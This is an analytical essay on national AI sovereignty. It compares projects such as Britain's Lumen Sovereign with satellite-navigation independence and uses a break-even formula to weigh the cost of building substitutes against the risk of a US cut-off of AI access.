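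Britain also has a language project, led by University College London with Bangor University and Nvidia. *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes a model that can reason in English and Welsh. About 850,000 people in Wales speak Welsh.

### Britain's Lumen Sovereign

British politicians and newspapers have given more attention to Lumen Sovereign, which the start-up Cosine calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. On 8 June, four days before the June 2026 directive, Cosine announced a coalition of companies and institutions to help design the model. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented a £400 million AI plan the same week. Cosine has computing time from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme but has not published its value.

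Lumen Sovereign is unfinished. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* calls it a planned model, while University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes it as a coding model that Cosine is already training. Both may be true if Cosine has started training but hasn't decided what it will sell. In July the company was still asking the public what the model should do and how to govern it (Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026)). Outside companies have no model to test, so "frontier" describes what Cosine hopes to build.

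The supporters include BAE Systems, BT, HSBC and Lloyds, but according to IT Brief UK they have signed memoranda of understanding for the design phase only. Such a memorandum costs a company very little and does not oblige it to buy anything.

Cosine promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure" in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026). It will train the model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the American company HPE built with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Cosine's chief executive told Nvidia that "Access to Isambard enables the project, full stop" (NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*). The promise is reasonable if it means no foreign company could switch the supercomputer off tomorrow, but Britain could not have built the machine without American suppliers.

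Cosine has to share Isambard-AI with other users, and the machine has about a twentieth of the chips in the cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski consider the working unit for frontier training. Lumen Sovereign is more plausible as a fallback than as a frontier model, since a bank could run it on its own premises if an American service stopped.

### How chip exports limit the substitute

If the American government wanted to cut a country off from AI, it could withhold both American models and the chips the country would need to build replacements. American export law covers Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because they depend on American technology. The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports to a particular country, set conditions and delay its decision.

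The UAE has the most experience of negotiating for American AI chips, and it got them by accepting terms about its suppliers, its security and its dealings with China. American companies have needed a licence to send it advanced AI chips since late 2023. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei as it sought a partnership with Microsoft, which then invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Six months later the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips or their equivalent, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

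Close allies have had easier access, but Washington can quickly change which countries it favours, as it did when it issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 and when it dropped the rule that May. Many governments are investing in their own AI because they fear that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence against them, as CNAS (2026) observed.

Timing matters more than ownership here, because an export ban can stop chips still on order but cannot remove those already in a national data centre. South Korea has approved funding for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, and if the United States blocked the delivery, the frontier project would have money but very few chips to train on. South Korea could retaliate to some extent, because Nvidia's chips need its high-bandwidth memory.

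South Korean companies such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions also design AI chips. These are mainly for inference, so they could help keep a fallback running but would not replace Nvidia's chips in training a frontier model. A fallback is therefore easier to protect than a place at the frontier, which requires new foreign chips every year or two.

A cloud service is easier to cut off than a chip. Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud. The emirate's data stays inside its borders, but an American order to Oracle could still stop the service, much as Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to switch off its models. Foreign shareholders worry governments less, because an investor that sells its shares in Mistral cannot take back a model that French ministries have already installed.

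The United States also wants to supply the substitutes. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for a programme that helps American companies sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as a single package, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). CNAS advises Washington to let partners build up their own capabilities with American technology, and to make access more predictable. A buyer could get a working data centre sooner by buying the package than by designing its own. But it would then depend on one government for its chips, cloud and models, so a single dispute could affect all three.

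## When building against denial pays, for satellites and for AI

Governments have spent between tens of millions and tens of billions of dollars to protect themselves against denials that mostly have not happened. A rough test helps to show when that is sensible. Building pays if

p × D × L × k + B > C

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that a denial begins in a given year |
| D | How many days it lasts |
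| L | What the country would lose per day if it had no substitute |
| k | The share of that loss the new system avoids, beyond what the cheapest alternative would avoid |
| B | Other yearly benefits, such as better accuracy, sales or bargaining power |
| C | The yearly cost of building and running the system |

The term k is the easiest to get wrong. If phones could avoid 80 per cent of the loss by switching to another country's free signal, and a national system would avoid 90 per cent, then k is 0.1, not 0.9, because the national system would avoid only a further 10 per cent of the loss.

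Much of what advocates of independence care about belongs in B. A government that makes concessions under threat of denial has lost something even if the denial never comes. B also has to include the concern about vassalage that Chirac and Macron raised, which nobody has quantified.

The test compares averages, but a government might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they would lose to fires on average. The test also treats p as fixed, although having an alternative might make a denial less likely.

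### A satellite system that costs $1 billion a year

Suppose a country has no other protection against losing GPS, and that C is $1 billion a year, D is 30 days, L is $1 billion a day, k is 0.5 and B is zero. These inputs are all assumed, but the cost is realistic, since it lies between the roughly €700 million a year that Europe has spent on Galileo and the $1.3 billion a year that the United States has spent on GPS since 2010. The American figure comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a 2019 presentation by O'Connor and Gallaher, two economists at RTI International.

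Each denial would cost $30 billion, and the system would save half of that. The break-even chance of denial is therefore

p = C ÷ (D × L × k) = 1 ÷ (30 × 1 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7% a year

The country should build if it expects a 30-day denial at least once every 15 years, which is a chance of about 6.7 per cent a year. The United States has not degraded the civilian signal worldwide since May 2000. If the chance had been 6.7 per cent a year, the probability of 26 years without degradation would have been about one in six. The record therefore suggests a lower chance, but doesn't rule out 6.7 per cent.

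Everyday benefits lower the break-even chance of denial a good deal. If drivers and farmers gained $600 million a year from the new system, it would fall to 2.7 per cent. If they gained $1 billion a year, the system would pay for itself even if access were never denied. Japan took roughly this view of its first satellites.

Delay, by contrast, raises the break-even chance, because the test assumes that protection begins as soon as the spending does. Galileo took 17 years to reach initial services. A country that spent $1 billion a year over 17 years of development and 20 years of operation would pay $37 billion for 20 years of protection, or $1.85 billion per protected year. Its break-even chance would rise to 12.3 per cent.

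### What the outage studies measured

The $1 billion a day comes from the study behind that presentation, *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019). Based on consultations with nearly 200 experts, it estimates that a 30-day outage would cost American businesses and consumers $30.3 billion, including $10.4 billion in maritime industries and $9.8 billion in telecommunications. Some large ports would come to a standstill at first and then gradually recover, while mobile networks would work well at first and get worse as their clocks drifted. An outage of several weeks in the spring planting season could cost up to 50 per cent more, because many American farmers steer their machinery by GPS.

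The British government's estimate of £7.64 billion for a week's disruption, or £1.09 billion a day, comes from *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), a study by the consultancy London Economics. Britain's economy is less than a seventh the size of America's, and as a share of the economy, the British estimate is about ten times the American one.

The two estimates differ partly in scope. Flytkjær and Sabri attribute £3.5 billion of the loss to the emergency services, which would take longer to locate callers and send crews, while the American study covers only the private sector. Even without that £3.5 billion, the British figure is several times higher. If L is this uncertain, the break-even chance is too.

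RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* states that the daily loss far outweighs the cost of building backup systems. That comparison leaves out p, so it weighs a possible loss against a certain cost. O'Connor and Gallaher also estimate that the benefits of GPS since 2010 have been about 100 times its cost. This estimate is a good argument for having satellite navigation, but not for building a second system, which adds much less than the first.

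### Why a denial would differ from an outage

Both studies consider the loss of every constellation at once, which might follow a severe solar storm. But if the United States denied GPS, the Russian, European and Chinese signals would still be available. Flytkjær and Sabri expect users whose receivers combine three or four constellations to notice little if one fails. Galileo's week-long outage in 2019 supports this.

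Some equipment can use only GPS, including cheap sensors, some aircraft and ship receivers built to rules that recognise only GPS, and older timing receivers in banks, telephone networks and power grids. Denial of GPS would affect these users at once, and a new national constellation would not help them until they replaced their receivers. Even then, the national constellation would add little, because the new receivers could also use Galileo.

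A false signal can do more harm than a missing one. When GLONASS broadcast wrong orbital data in April 2014, many receivers in Europe were using only GLONASS and GPS, and they had no way to determine which was right. Flytkjær and Sabri report that some jumped back and forth between two positions and others took the average. In Asia, receivers that also used BeiDou rejected the GLONASS data because the other two systems agreed. If the United States ever added deliberate error to GPS again, a third constellation would therefore be worth more than a second, and a fifth would add very little.

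A government that wanted to do harm could also choose a damaging time, such as the planting season or the first week of a war. In a war zone it would probably jam the open signals of every system, including the new one, and then k would be close to zero. The studies are least useful for armed forces, because O’Connor and Gallaher exclude the value of GPS for defence. An army that depends on encrypted GPS could have a much higher L and k, because it has fewer substitutes than a motorist.

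The case for Britain's cancelled constellation depends heavily on k. At £4 billion over ten years, the system would have cost £400 million a year before running costs. If k were 0.5, it would break even if the chance of a week-long denial were 10.5 per cent a year. If Galileo and the other systems kept working and k were only 0.05, it would break even only if there were more than one such denial a year.

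The clocks and radio masts that Britain is now paying for do better. They cost £319 million, or about £32 million a year over ten years, again before running costs. Flytkjær and Sabri think that a suitable mix of backup technologies could cut the loss from a week's outage by almost half. If the British package achieved half that reduction, it would break even at a 1.7 per cent yearly chance of a week-long outage, or one in 60 years. The relevant chance is also higher, because these backups would help in any outage.

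### A frontier lab against a 19-day cut-off

Leicht's plan for a frontier lab would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Assume that the United States was certain to cut off access to frontier AI for 19 days every year, so that p is 1, and that B is zero. The avoided loss per day would have to be at least

L × k = C ÷ (p × D) = $125 billion ÷ 19 ≈ $6.6 billion

The likely founders in Leicht's plan, the EU, Canada and Australia, together produce roughly $70 billion of goods and services a day. If a cut-off were certain every year, the lab would have to save them nearly a tenth of that output on each day of the cut-off. If the yearly chance of a cut-off were 10 per cent, the lab would have to save them $66 billion a day, almost their entire output.

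The cut-off of June 2026, when customers had easy substitutes, cost nothing like that.

Nobody can estimate p well from one event. Only one order of this kind has been issued in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, which is statistically compatible with anything from less than 1 per cent a year to more than one a year. Even the top of that range does not justify the plan if each cut-off lasts only 19 days.

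If the lab earned $100 billion a year from sales, the remaining cost would be $25 billion and the required saving would fall to $1.3 billion a day. Pieter Garicano and Grimm would put B near zero, because they think the second mover earns nothing. So the lab's commercial prospects may matter more to the calculation than the exact chance of a denial.

The lab would also need time before it could deploy a frontier model, up to two years by Leicht's hopeful estimate. Four years of spending would then buy about two years of protection, which doubles the required saving to about $13 billion a day.

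### The same test for a fallback

A fallback might cost $300 million a year, in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates for a state with little AI capability. If a 19-day cut-off were certain every year, the fallback would have to save about $16 million on each day of the cut-off to break even. A country would lose about that much if 316,000 office workers, each costing $50 an hour, lost an hour of work a day. Losses on that scale are plausible for a medium-sized country whose public offices have come to depend on AI.

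This table gives the avoided loss per day at which each project breaks even, with B at zero. The chances and durations are assumptions.

| Denial | Frontier lab, $125 billion a year | Fallback, $300 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days, certain every year | $6.6 billion | $16 million |
| 19 days, 10% yearly chance | $66 billion | $158 million |
| One year, 5% yearly chance | $6.8 billion | $16 million |
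| Two years, 5% yearly chance | $3.4 billion | $8 million |
| Two years, 10% yearly chance | $1.7 billion | $4 million |

The two columns measure different things because k depends on the alternatives. When one American company withdraws a model, the cheapest alternative is another American company's model, so a fallback saves very little. The fallback becomes valuable when all the American companies withdraw their models. For the frontier lab, the cheapest alternative is the fallback, so the lab's estimated value includes only what a frontier model could do during a denial that a somewhat older model could not.

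### Long and permanent denials

A 5 per cent chance of losing access for a year justifies about as much spending as a certain 19-day cut-off every year. A 10 per cent chance of losing access for two years lowers the lab's break-even point to a loss of $1.7 billion per day of cut-off. That is about 2.5 per cent of the founders' daily output, which is no longer absurd if AI has become essential to most industries by then.

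If a denial were permanent, a country could start building its own data centre once access ended, and D would depend on how long that took. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives about two years as the time needed to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, so two years is a sensible minimum for D. If the United States withheld chips as well, the country might not be able to build at all, and D could be much longer. This possibility is the strongest argument for building early, because chips already in a national data centre would keep working.

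The loss per day would probably grow during a long denial. A country that lost only the newest models would notice little at first, and would then fall further behind as the frontier moved on. If the daily loss rises steadily from zero, the total grows with the square of the duration:

total loss = ½ × g × D²

where g is the amount by which the daily loss rises each day. A two-year denial is 38 times as long as a 19-day one, and on this assumption it would do nearly 1,500 times as much damage. The June cut-off is therefore weak evidence about what a long one would cost. If the United States withdrew the older models too, the loss would be large from the first day.

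### A fixed target and a moving one

A navigation system finished late is still useful. Drivers needed to know their position to within a few metres in 2008, when Galileo was supposed to start, and needed about the same accuracy in 2016, when it did.

Frontier models improve every few months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. The best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, a model that is eight months late is about nine points behind. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about eight points.

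The cost of keeping up also rises. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the cost rises about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5. At Epoch's rate, the cost would rise about twelvefold over a two-year construction period. A government that sized its first training run to match today's frontier would therefore have too little computing power to keep up before construction was finished.

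Other estimates are lower. Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of 2 to 3.5 times a year. The writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's data on the most expensive single training run, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. That growth is closer to doubling every year.

One training run is only a small part of what a leading lab spends. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to about $160 billion a year, more than the yearly budget in Leicht's plan. Growth this fast cannot last long. But C is not constant for a lab that means to stay at the frontier, whereas spending on GPS has stayed at roughly $1.3 billion a year.

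### Has progress sped up?

Recent data suggest that the frontier may now be moving faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model.

The evaluation group METR then analysed the 13 models in the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, so the later models did not face an easier test.

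The change may reflect OpenAI's own situation more than progress across the field. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the curve should flatten. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a different problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which is that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

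Separate evidence does reflect that later stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. A middle power should at least not plan on a slowdown. If one came, latecomers would find it much easier to catch up, as Pieter Garicano and Grimm acknowledge.

### Combining signals and combining models

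Adding a second constellation makes positioning more accurate, partly because random errors cancel out. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the position falls roughly with the square root of the number of satellites. Going from the 12 GPS satellites above the horizon on average to 21 with Galileo would cut the error by about a quarter. Users get this benefit every day, whether or not anyone denies them access to GPS, so it counts towards B.

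AI models are harder to combine than satellite signals, because averaging a good answer with a worse one seldom improves it. They can still share work. The essay *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes using a frontier model to assign jobs to cheaper models and check the results. That saves money, but the frontier model is still American. A sovereign model would also give its country's negotiators an alternative to compare prices against. Neither benefit is automatic, unlike the accuracy a phone gains when it picks up more satellites.

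### Refusing one user at a time

An AI company can refuse service to a single ministry or firm, which the owner of an open navigation signal can hardly do. Denial is therefore more likely for AI (a higher p), because the supplier loses less by it, but each denial does less damage to the country as a whole (a lower L).

National totals are then misleading. Cutting off one air force, or one company that designs chips, would barely reduce a country's output on the day it happened, but could still be what the government feared most. The practical response is to give the likely targets a fallback first, which costs much less than protecting everyone. A satellite programme can't do this, because its owner must launch nearly the whole constellation to serve even one user.

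### Keeping the weights

Some users can manage without navigation signals for a while because they have good clocks. Flytkjær and Sabri expect British finance to lose nothing in a week-long outage, because traders and stock exchanges have precise oscillators that keep time after the signal stops, which engineers call holdover. These clocks slowly drift, so their owners eventually need the signal again.

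Stored weights are a kind of holdover for AI. The model keeps working, but it falls behind the frontier and its information becomes outdated. Stored weights reduce k for a frontier lab, because anyone can store them cheaply, and raise k for the machines needed to run them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of stored weights depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models. Researchers measure this lag as the time since the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. Recent estimates range from four to seven months.

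| Tasks | Estimate by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Long cyber tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber capability overall | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which uses the same capability index. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found a smaller lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open models. The latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is for the next version, GLM-5.3. These results do not show whether the gap is closing, because the institutions use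 different tests.

A model that is only a few months behind can perform much worse. The American testing centre CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to penetrate, Kimi K3 completed all the steps once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, though the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

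Small differences in how reliably models complete each step become large differences over a long task. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 93 per cent of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, and a model that succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time would finish about two in three. This may be why AISI found a longer lag on long tasks than on narrow ones.

### Where a few months matter

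The lag matters most where someone is working against the user. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* gives the example of software flaws, which selected defenders could start repairing sooner because they had early access to Mythos. Defenders who get such a model six months later miss that head start. An open-weight fallback is also available to every attacker, so at best it gives defenders the same tool. The essay puts military work, intelligence and financial markets in the same category.

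Getting used to a better model also makes losing it seem worse. Pieter Garicano and Grimm wrote that after a few days with Fable 5, they found Opus 4.8 painful to use even for tasks where it had seemed helpful before. That is a real loss, but a weak reason to spend $125 billion a year, since they had been content with Opus 4.8 the week before.

A model that lags behind the frontier is good enough for much work, as Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued. Checking a tax declaration does not get harder because a foreign rival has a better model. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes using open models with about 30 billion parameters for legal research, and frontier models for coding and for checking the smaller ones. It also warns that getting good results from weaker models takes time and expensive expertise, so their low price per token can be misleading.

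On fixed tasks like these, a denial also tends to end by itself. If open-weight models trail by seven months, a country that loses access to a model can expect to download one about as good roughly 210 days later, provided someone still publishes one. With D limited to 210 days and an assumed 5 per cent yearly chance of denial, the frontier lab would have to save about $12 billion a day to pay for itself. It would have to save that much on tasks where an older model is nearly as good and k is therefore small.
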